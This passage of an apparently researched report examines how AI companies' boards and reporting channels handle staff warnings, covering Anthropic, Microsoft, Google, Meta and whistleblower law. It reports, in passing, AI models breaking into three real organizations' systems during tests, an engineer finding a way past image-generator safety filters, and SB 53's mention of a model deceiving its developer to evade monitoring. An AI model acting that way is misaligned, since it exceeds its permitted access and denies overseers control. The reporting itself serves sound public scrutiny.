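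Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that it might make decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests," The Straits Times reported. Shareholders who read that before buying will find it hard to claim that an expensive delay surprised them.

Anthropic has given up revenue for safety at least once. In April 2026, it restricted access to its Claude Mythos model after internal tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On June 9, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, and kept the original Mythos for selected partners. Gadinis credits the agreement between the trust and the founders with helping to delay Mythos, but he told NPR that "this was at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack."

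The Mythos delay is therefore weak evidence about the trust. The founders wanted the delay too, and nobody has described the trustees as pressing for it. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance is weak evidence for the same reason. Talks broke down over this in February 2026, and the company's executives publicly defended the refusal. A real test would be a release that the founders wanted and the trustees opposed, but no such case is publicly known.

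Even then, Gadinis points out, the trustees cannot make the directors' everyday decisions and would have to go to the effort of replacing the directors. They would also be opposing the company's central plan. As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic intends to use its models to build better ones, and says it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

The listing makes it harder for Anthropic to hold back, because a delay will now affect its share price immediately. The company ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Tallarita expects investors to press the company when a delay affects the share price. Gadinis also sees a benefit, because a public company must disclose more and answer more questions. He thinks this scrutiny could be as powerful as the formal structure.

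### Reporting a breach of the safety framework

From October 2024 until its rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, described an internal channel for reporting breaches of its rules. Employees could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who runs the framework. The policy required a way for complaints about that officer to reach at least one director. Anthropic promised to investigate reports, correct confirmed breaches and protect the people who reported them.

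The officer had to update the board regularly on substantial breaches and overall trends, but did not have to give the trust the same updates. When executives decided that a model was safe enough to release under the framework, they had to send both the board and the trust their decision, the underlying report and any internal or outside feedback before releasing it. A trustee could therefore have seen a safety team's objection to a release without learning that someone had reported a breach.

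California's SB 53 has since made part of this a legal duty. The largest developers must give employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

Under the framework, non-disparagement clauses also could not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clauses existed. In June 2024, weeks after the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, had written that some people left Anthropic under non-disparagement agreements they could not mention. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that some severance agreements had contained such terms. He said Anthropic had removed them from its standard agreements, that anyone who had signed could say so, and that the company would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

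An employee can use this kind of channel to report that the company broke a rule, but it is much less useful to someone who thinks the rule is too weak. The 2026 rewrite changed the most important rules, those on when Anthropic would stop.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain danger levels until it had adequate safeguards. If safety work fell behind, the company would have to pause, whatever its competitors did. A new framework, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that promise. *Semafor* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

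The rewrite separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company committed to publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safety work and regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. It kept the stricter safeguards mainly as recommendations for every developer.

Anthropic's main reason was a version of the race argument. It said that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do research on the newest models. Jared Kaplan, a founder and the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not have helped anyone. Anthropic also argued that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards without help. For example, protecting a model from a determined foreign government may require cooperation from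 intelligence agencies.

The second reason is fairly strong, because a promise that nobody can keep gives little protection. But the company could have kept its promise to pause and admitted that the pause might have to be long. The first reason depends on what rivals would do, and critics worried about how the new condition would work in practice. *Transformer* headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses," and Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that removing fixed thresholds could let danger grow gradually without any single moment that raised the alarm.

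The condition also fails when a pause would matter most. Suppose three companies are close together and each promises to pause only if it has a significant lead. None has one, so none pauses, however dangerous their models become. All three could be acting sincerely. They would pause only if they agreed to do so together or a government forced them to.

Under the old framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the trust. The trustees could object to a change but could not veto it. If they had strongly opposed the rewrite, which was the most important change to Anthropic's safety rules, their remaining option would have been to replace directors. But their appointees did not yet hold a majority of the board when the rewrite came in February 2026, and the trust filled its fourth seat two months later.

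Delaware law leaves this decision largely to the directors. A rewrite can also reduce the company's exposure to fines under SB 53, because the company no longer has to keep promises it has withdrawn.

### The pauses of summer 2026

Anthropic did voluntarily pause some work five months later. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI had announced its own break-in about a week earlier, and that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

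In a post on August 31, Anthropic said it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside parties and had paused for several weeks its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. The company said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension."

These pauses are evidence against the claim that Anthropic will never slow down by itself. Anthropic lost research time, and no rival had agreed to match the pauses, though OpenAI paused some of its own training that August. But Anthropic suspended only particular tests and training tasks, while the pause in the old pledge covered whole models. It also acted after its models had broken into other people's computers, when carrying on unchanged would have been hard to defend to customers or regulators. It released its next flagship, Claude Opus 5.5, on September 22.

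The roles of the board and the trust in the pauses are not public. Executives could have ordered the pauses without consulting either body. If they did, the pauses are evidence of the executives' judgment and reveal little about the structure meant to restrain the executives.

### Sharma and Coxon

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until he resigned on February 9, 2026, two weeks before the new framework took effect. He had worked on defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on chatbots' tendency to flatter users. In a public farewell letter, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He added that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

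Sharma named no decision, product or executive, so a director could hardly have investigated his complaint. His letter does not mention a formal report, though he wrote that he was proud of his work on "internal transparency mechanisms." Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his research, that he had not been its head of safety, and that current and former employees were free to speak about safety concerns. Sharma did not link his departure to the rewrite, although the two happened close together.

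Jacob Coxon gave a far more direct warning on September 8. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He also claimed that many executives and senior researchers toned down their fears for the press. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as writing, "I hear the same people express fear privately."

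According to the Turkish translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that many of his colleagues at OpenAI had not fully absorbed the risks. His colleagues at Anthropic understood them, he thought, but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this an arrogant gamble that no private company should start from its internal chat. He was more hopeful about an agreement among American companies, because incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had made one more feasible.

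Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually "skip steps in the oversight process." He left Anthropic after only four months, before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He also had little time to see how it handled a hard decision.

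Coxon's posts do not mention a complaint through Anthropic's internal channel, and that channel would not have suited his objection well. He objected to the company's strategy, which its founders chose and its directors knew about, and did not allege a breach of the framework. An investigator could have confirmed every fact in his posts without finding that anyone had broken a rule.

### What speaking freely changed

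Some of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him while still working at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. ETV Bharat counted two current employees who agreed with him.

Few companies preparing to sell shares to the public would let a senior scientist endorse the claim that they were gambling with people's lives. No report suggests that Anthropic punished either employee. But OpenAI also tolerated harsh criticism from its staff until it dismissed three of them in October over how they handled information. Hubinger gave an opinion and revealed no secret design, so his case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an employee who told outsiders why a new model was dangerous.

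Anthropic did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about Coxon. On September 12, four days after Coxon's posts, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. The Los Angeles Times treats it as a response to Coxon. Amodei argued that building AI too fast was reckless, but that refusing to build it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

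Inviting the evaluators is the clearest change to follow Coxon's warning, though the summer's break-ins had already given Anthropic good reason to do so. Amodei could also have been planning the essay before Coxon left. Coxon's posts drew more than 125 million views, which probably made it harder to stay silent. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

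The pace of Anthropic's work is harder to connect to any warning. That autumn, METR concluded that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before. According to NPR, METR's researchers attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI to assist its own staff, and found no clear bottleneck that would slow it. Amodei used a driving analogy on CNBC, saying that AI now made it possible to go 200 miles an hour instead of 60, and that Anthropic might choose to go 90 and spend the rest on safety. On that scale, METR's estimate would be about 120, though Amodei's figures were not measurements.

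At the listing on November 19, Amodei said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he added. The February framework had made a pause depend on a significant lead, and thezvi reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. Amodei's spoken promise had no such condition. If the directors want to hold him to it, they could put it back into the framework. Employees would then have a written rule to cite when they thought the company had broken it.

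## Warnings inside Microsoft, Google and Meta

OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so their directors can hardly avoid discussing it. Microsoft's directors also oversee office software, cloud computing and video games, and Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. The boards of companies this large have many other subjects to cover, which leaves less time for a warning about one AI product. Executives also have less financial reason to report the warning to the board, since the product could fail without much effect on the company's value.

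### An image generator at Microsoft

Shane Jones led a team of software engineers at Microsoft but did not work on Copilot Designer, the company's image generator, which used OpenAI's DALL·E 3 model. He tested Copilot Designer in his spare time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Around the start of December 2023, he found what he believed was a way past some of the filters meant to stop DALL·E 3 from producing harmful images.

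Jones told his managers on December 1, and they sent him to Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. The staff replied, in a message Jones gave to GeekWire, that the system covered threats to Microsoft's own network and accounts. They suggested he try OpenAI's website and closed the case that day. Jones wrote to OpenAI on December 9 and heard nothing. On December 14, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, urging OpenAI's directors to suspend DALL·E 3. He also addressed it to Microsoft, which had an observer on OpenAI's board.

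Jones told his managers about the post. His manager soon replied that Microsoft's legal department wanted him to delete it immediately and would email him the reasons. He deleted it, but says the lawyers never gave him reasons or spoke to him, though he asked repeatedly. Months later, he still did not know whether Microsoft had passed his letter on to OpenAI's board.

He wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general on January 30, 2024, after fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift had spread online. On February 14, he posted in an internal forum for senior leaders, calling for Copilot Designer to be temporarily withdrawn. The post drew more than 70,000 views. He also met managers responsible for the product, but it stayed on the market.

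By then, Jones was no longer complaining only about a trick for getting past the filters. He said that harmless requests could also produce harmful pictures. The words "car accident," for example, sometimes produced a sexualized image of a woman. Microsoft and OpenAI said they had investigated his report and found that the technique did not bypass their safety filters. That response addressed only his first complaint. OpenAI had partly conceded the second in October 2023, when it disclosed that DALL·E 3 sometimes sexualized women without being asked to.

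### What Jones asked the directors to do

On March 6, 2024, Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and to the four members of the Microsoft board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Jones (2024), in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, asked the directors for three independent inquiries:

1. whether the legal department had interfered with OpenAI's board by having his open letter removed
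2. why managers kept marketing AI products without telling consumers, including children, about known risks
3. whether Microsoft's system for reporting AI incidents could cope with a serious one

The third would have been the easiest for directors to act on, because they could have checked Jones's claims in an afternoon. He wrote that employees sent AI concerns to an email address that reached five people. They got no tracking number, and he knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader on Copilot Designer had told him that the office running the address did not forward reports about the product to its managers. If so, the managers might never see a warning, even if no one had decided to ignore it. Microsoft already had a well-developed system for cybersecurity threats, but Jones had been turned away when he tried to use it.

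Microsoft told O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, that it appreciated Jones's testing and had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels." Jones had used at least two of them. By March 8, the company had blocked several of the requests he had complained about, and the tool refused to draw children with assault rifles. It still produced violent car crashes and Disney characters, The Decoder noted. Microsoft had also strengthened its filters after the Swift images, so it had addressed part of the problem. But it blocked these requests after three months of internal complaints, and within two days of the press coverage.

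*Shane Jones*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, describes Jones as still an engineering manager at Microsoft and says OpenAI later thanked him publicly for finding another flaw. Any customer could produce the pictures he had exposed, so Microsoft would have had difficulty accusing him of leaking secrets, which is what OpenAI accused several of its researchers of doing.

He addressed his letter to directors by name, but there is no public evidence that they discussed it, answered it or ordered any of the inquiries. The FTC confirmed only that it had received its copy. Shareholders would have had a weak case against the directors for doing nothing. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, so Delaware's oversight duty does not directly bind its board, and an image generator is far less central to Microsoft's business than ice cream was to Blue Bell's.

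### Google's attempts at outside oversight

Jones cited Google as the better example because it had stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people soon after users complained of historically absurd results. But Google was responding to public ridicule, which reaches executives without an internal channel. Google had also tried to give outsiders or a separate body some say over its AI, with little success.

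When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board but never announced the members. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure like those nonprofits use. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report of May 2021, they thought a single corporation should not control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year, and the newspaper reported that a body made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

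DeepMind had little leverage to negotiate for independence because it relied on its parent company's money. It lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent wrote off about £1.1 billion of its debt that year. The directors of Alphabet, which owns Google, would have struggled to explain to shareholders why they had given up control of a laboratory they were funding. OpenAI's founders had an easier task because they set up their nonprofit before any investor could object. Independence might have given DeepMind's researchers a separate board to take their warnings to, with duties beyond making a profit. No vote by Alphabet's directors on the proposal is publicly known.

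Google's outside ethics council lasted nine days. The company announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019, with eight members who were to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew, and on April 4 Google dissolved the council, saying it could not function as intended.

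In this case, employees opposed the oversight body, and management gave in. Supporters of the council could reasonably say that a group meant to represent society needed conservatives, while the petitioners thought James would endanger people whom AI systems already treated badly. But the council could only advise, so Google lost no check on its decisions by closing it. Employees with a concern about a product still had only the same internal routes as before.

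### Gebru's exit and Hinton's departure

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020, she and several co-authors wrote a paper about the dangers of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They warned about the models' energy use, the prejudices the models absorbed from their training text, and readers' tendency to mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names.

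The two sides agree on much of what happened next. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said. She told her managers that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group, complaining about her treatment and telling colleagues to stop doing diversity paperwork because it changed nothing. On December 2, Google wrote that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and that parts of her email were not what it expected of a manager.

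Gebru says Google fired her, while Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said she had resigned. Dean also defended the decision on the paper, saying the paper overlooked recent work on saving energy and reducing bias, and that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks. Colleagues replied that Google had rarely enforced that deadline.

Even by Google's account, Gebru had offered to negotiate a leaving date and the company chose to end her employment at once. Dean may have been right that the paper missed relevant research, but reviewers normally ask authors to fix such omissions, and Google has never shown that these were too serious for a revision. In February 2021, Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been looking for evidence of how Google had treated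 Gebru.

More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest letter. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, apologized to staff for the distrust that Gebru's exit had caused and promised a review. He is also an Alphabet director, so at least one board member knew of the dispute. There is no public evidence that the outside directors read the paper or considered her exit at the time. In 2021, the investment firm Trillium Asset Management proposed an independent review of Alphabet's whistleblower protections. The board opposed it, and shareholders voted it down.

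Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 at the age of 75, after ten years there. He rejected descriptions of his departure as a protest. After *The New York Times* reported his fears about the technology, he wrote that he had left so he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google, and that "Google has acted very responsibly." He has not described taking a warning to Alphabet's directors and being ignored, and he did not blame a contract or a threat for his earlier restraint. This matters to a board because a senior scientist who likes the company may keep quiet to avoid harming it, and directors would then hear less from one of the people best able to judge the danger.

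### Meta's chatbots and minors

At Meta, the warnings about chatbots reached the most powerful director, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive and chairman. The evidence comes from internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained in a lawsuit. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) described them in January.

Meta was preparing to release AI companions, chatbots that play a character such as a friend or romantic partner. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, its head of child safety policy, objected that adults would be able to create underage romantic characters, which he did not consider "advisable or defensible." Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, thought sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked whether Meta wanted to be known for that.

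The messages give a mixed picture of Zuckerberg's response. In February, an employee reported that he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. He appears to have agreed with Sinha and Davis on the second point. But according to a summary of a February 20 meeting, he also wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and framed around choice and non-censorship. In March, employees wrote that he had rejected controls that would have let parents turn the chatbots off. They added that staff were working on romantic chatbots for users under 18.

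The filing cites no messages from Zuckerberg himself, so the case against him depends on what employees wrote about his views. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of "cherry-picking" and said that even the chosen documents showed Zuckerberg ruling out explicit chatbots for younger users. He did not address the parental controls in that reply. Zuckerberg is the only director Reuters mentions as having received the warnings, and no public evidence shows that the independent directors heard about them before the press did.

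In August 2025, Reuters revealed a document of more than 200 pages in which Meta set out for staff what its chatbots could say. The rules permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but called the passages on children erroneous and contrary to its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Meta spokesman Andy Stone also admitted that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently.

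Meta therefore had a review process, and several departments had approved rules the company could not defend in public. An internal channel for complaints would have helped little if it had sent them back to the same reviewers. Senator Edward J. Markey's office published a letter criticizing Meta for revising the rules only after Reuters exposed them. Markey had written to Zuckerberg about the chatbots in September 2023, before the companions came out, addressing him as both chairman and chief executive. Meta removed teenagers' access to the companions in January 2026, two years after Sinha's objection, and said it would build a new version.

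### Former employees and the courts

On September 9, 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee. They had studied users of Meta's virtual reality headsets, not its chatbots. They alleged that Meta's lawyers had restricted research into harm to children and that managers had ordered staff to delete evidence. Sattizahn said that a teenager in Germany had told researchers that adults had propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality, and that the researchers had to erase the recording.

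Meta called the allegations nonsense and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without parental consent. That could explain the erased recording, but not a wider effort to keep researchers from asking about children. Lawyers have a reason to discourage such questions, since shareholders or injured families can later use written findings in court. If researchers never write a finding down, the directors cannot receive it. Neither witness's account establishes that the complaints reached Meta's board.

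In August 2026, a Meta whistleblower told a federal jury in California that Zuckerberg had ignored calls to put children's safety first while praising the company's record in public, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*. Zuckerberg was due to testify in the same trial. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported that a settlement with the states ended the trial before he could. The public lost a chance to hear him say under oath what he had known and whether he had told the other directors.

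The settlement, which covers nearly every state, could cost Meta up to $18 billion, or slightly more than a month of its 2025 revenue. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that Meta also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook, and that it denies having designed them to addict young people. New Mexico stayed out and won $942 million in its own case about minors' safety, and the court also ordered age checks and time limits, according to CBS News' *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case*. These cases mostly concern the design of social media, so the sums don't show how much harm from the chatbots could cost Meta. But they show that harm to children can cost even a company of Meta's size enough to belong on its board's agenda.

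### Founders' votes and shareholder resolutions

Meta's independent directors could have demanded to see the safety staff's objections and voted to keep minors away from the AI companions. But Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes, so he can replace any director who opposes him. His control might also help safety, since he could delay a profitable product without investors being able to remove him. Either way, the outcome depends on his judgment, and staff who fail to persuade him can't appeal to anyone in the company with the power to overrule him.

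Shareholders can put a proposal to the annual meeting if they have held a modest stake for long enough, but most proposals are only requests to the board. In 2023 and 2024, the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta to report on the risks of false information produced by generative AI. All three boards opposed the proposals, and none passed. The last column of the table shows estimated support among shareholders other than the founders, assuming that the founders voted against the proposals and that all shares were voted.

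| Company | Date of vote | Share of all votes in favor | Estimated share without the founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2023 | About 21% | About 21%; no founder has control |
| Alphabet | June 2024 | About 18% | About 36% |
| Meta | May 2024 | About 17% | About 43% |

The request did worst at Meta, although Meta's outside shareholders probably supported it most. If all of them had voted for it, it would still have lost by 61% to 39%. American rules let a company leave out a proposal that has already failed three times in five years if it got less than 25% in the latest vote. At Meta, a proposal needs about 64% of the outside votes to reach 25%. In November 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission's staff stopped ruling on most companies' requests to exclude proposals for the coming season, which left companies freer to decide which proposals to exclude.

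A failed vote can still put pressure on a board that shareholders can remove, such as Microsoft's. In December 2024, about 36% of the votes at Microsoft supported a proposal for a report on how the company obtained data to train its AI. Neither that proposal nor Arjuna's covered whether the board received employees' warnings, so shareholders would not have learned what happened to Jones's letter even if both had passed.

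Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can still sue the directors. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that a Delaware court approved the $190 million settlement of one such suit in April. The shareholders claimed that Zuckerberg and other directors had repeatedly failed to stop privacy violations at Facebook, and that the board had agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion partly to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. They had sought at least $7 billion. Oversight claims rarely go to trial. This one did in July 2025, but the parties settled after one day of testimony, so no judge ruled on whether the directors had done their duty. A similar suit over the chatbots would need proof of what the directors knew, and the messages made public in New Mexico could provide that proof only for Zuckerberg.

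## What happens to employees who warn, and what the law protects

Gebru, Aschenbrenner and three of OpenAI's safety researchers lost their jobs after raising concerns, while Jones kept his at Microsoft. Well-known cases like these can't show which outcome is more common, because reporters rarely hear about warnings that led to a quiet fix. Studies of many companies give a broader picture, but most of the evidence comes from other industries.

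### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with 2,171 shareholder suits brought against companies between 1996 and 2004. They kept only suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped those that looked frivolous, such as suits that judges had dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 cases of alleged fraud. For each case, they read about 800 news articles to work out who first brought the alleged fraud to light.

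The company's own management or board exposed 64 of the 216 cases. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls), analysts, the press or industry regulators. Auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%. Employees come across evidence in the course of their work, while most outsiders have to look for it.

Speaking up often damaged employees' careers. In 14 of the 17 cases where employees were publicly named, they said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or ended up with reduced duties. In ten more cases, the whistleblowers stayed anonymous. George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, raised operational safety problems and appeared on the cover of *Time*. His coworkers shunned him, and he said, "If I had it to do over again, I wouldn't."

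Fourteen out of 17 is 82%, but that rate can't be generalized to all employees who raise a concern. The sample is tiny, and one executive appears in it more than once. Some of the harm was not retaliation, since a court sentenced one of the 17, a vice president of the healthcare company HealthSouth, to 27 months. Most importantly, Dyck and colleagues counted only whoever first brought a fraud into the open. For Enron that was the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the executive the media called the Enron whistleblower. The study leaves out employees whose managers listened and fixed the problem, as well as people who stayed silent because they expected even worse treatment.

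*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found harm to the whistleblower's career in 43–57% of its cases. Whistleblowers in four of the 30 cases received death threats. Only 13% reported anonymously, and most turned to more independent recipients over time, as Pierson and Jones did when they went first to their managers and finally to regulators.

Rewards seem to bring more people forward than protection does. The False Claims Act lets people who expose a company's fraud against the American government sue and keep 15–30% of the money recovered. Such suits are common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that employees in regulated industries were generally quicker to speak up.

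The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of listed companies from retaliation but offered them no reward for exposing fraud. In one study, the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13% after the act. Only five employee cases came after it, so the drop may be due to chance, but nothing in the study suggests that job protection alone helped. An employer who can't fire a whistleblower can still pass them over for promotion, and colleagues can still shun them.

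A whistleblower reward would be harder to design for AI. A share of the money recovered is worth nothing if the warning comes before anyone has been hurt, which is when a warning about a dangerous model is most useful. The reward would also have to be very large to matter to some AI staff. The successful whistleblowers under the False Claims Act collected $46.7 million on average, about what the average Anthropic employee holds in equity.

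### What hotline records show

Most warnings stay inside the company, where researchers rarely see them. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses records from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for other companies. The records covered nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. They included the type of report and how managers handled it, but not what the employee had written.

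About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Another 16% alleged dishonest business practices, 12% misuse of company property and 8% unsafe workplaces. Accounting complaints, the only kind for which the law requires a hotline, made up 0.7%.

Companies that received more internal reports later paid fewer and smaller government fines and faced fewer major lawsuits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study. A company that used its hotline one standard deviation more than another, roughly the difference between average and heavy use, had 6.9% fewer lawsuits pending over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Heavier use did not lead to more reports to regulators.

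The researchers think reports help managers deal with problems early, but well-run companies may both encourage reports and have fewer problems. The companies that used their hotlines most were also more profitable, and those with weaker corporate governance used theirs less. The researchers controlled for these kinds of differences, but the study was not a randomized experiment, so it cannot establish that the reports prevented the lawsuits.

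Directors still have reason to worry when internal reports fall. Boeing's safety committee learned in December 2023 that Speak Up reports had fallen, and a door plug blew out of one of its planes the following month. One company proves little, but a board is probably wrong to take a falling count as good news.

Pressure from colleagues or managers may keep the number of reports low. The accounting firm EY surveyed 5,464 directors, managers and other staff in 53 countries and territories. Of those who had used a reporting channel, 54% said they had faced pressure not to report (reported in Insurance Journal, 2024).

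Rewards for reporting outside the company may also reduce internal reporting. After a 2010 law offered rewards for reporting financial misconduct to the authorities, accounting complaints became a smaller share of hotline reports. The Justice Department now has an award program too, and Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) warns companies that the program may make internal reporting harder to encourage. A reward can therefore help a regulator learn of a danger but make directors less likely to hear of it first.

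### How far this applies to AI companies

Neither study is enough to predict what would happen to an AI researcher who warned about a model. Dyck and colleagues studied fraud, which is illegal and which investigators can often prove from documents. A claim that a model is too dangerous to release is partly a forecast, and the company may have to run expensive tests to check it. Stubben and Welch mostly studied personnel complaints, and they measured success by lawsuits and fines, which a hotline could reduce without ever receiving a useful warning about a rare catastrophe.

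AI employees who warn could also face different personal consequences than the fraud whistleblowers did. Leike found similar work at Anthropic within weeks, which few of those whistleblowers could have done. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and an employee who leaves early may give up millions of dollars in unvested shares.

There seems to be no published survey of how many AI employees know about their company's reporting channels or trust them. AIWI, the whistleblower support group, has designed one that screens out impostors with questions only industry staff should be able to answer. *Call on AI Companies* describes the best evidence so far, which comes from the group's interviews with current and former staff. Many of them did not know, understand or trust their company's channel. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedure. Another expected "subtle,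 indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." These interviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because the group campaigns for better protection and people who distrust their employer are more likely to talk to it.

OpenAI employees would have a clear reason to distrust the company's internal reporting channels. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, these channels run through the legal team, which would also defend the company if the employee sued.

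### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect only people who report violations. Suppose a researcher thinks a new model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The company has run every test it promised, published the results honestly and decided the risk is acceptable. The researcher may be right that the decision is reckless, but has no violation to report, so these laws would not protect them.

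The United States has no general federal whistleblower law, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, even a legal one, but only when they come from government employees. Laws for private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud under Sarbanes-Oxley, and most states protect only reports of illegal acts. If an OpenAI employee had warned the government in the spring of 2026 that the company's agents might break into another company's systems, it is unclear whether any federal law would have protected them.

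The gap narrows when the law holds a company to its own statements. Anthropic now has public shareholders, so an employee who reasonably believes it has misled them about a danger can report securities fraud. OpenAI has no public shareholders yet. But reporting fraud helps only if the company has said something false, and Anthropic already warns investors of catastrophe in its prospectus.

### What SB 53 gives employees

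The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects some warnings about dangers that don't break any law. Its ban on retaliation applies to any company that has used, or begun to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, which only the largest developers do.

The law covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." These incidents include the theft of model weights that leads to harm, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The definition clearly includes safety testers and security staff, but probably not most engineers, salespeople or lawyers.

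A covered employee may make two kinds of protected disclosure. One is that a catastrophic risk from the company's work puts the public in "specific and substantial danger." The risk must be a foreseeable one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
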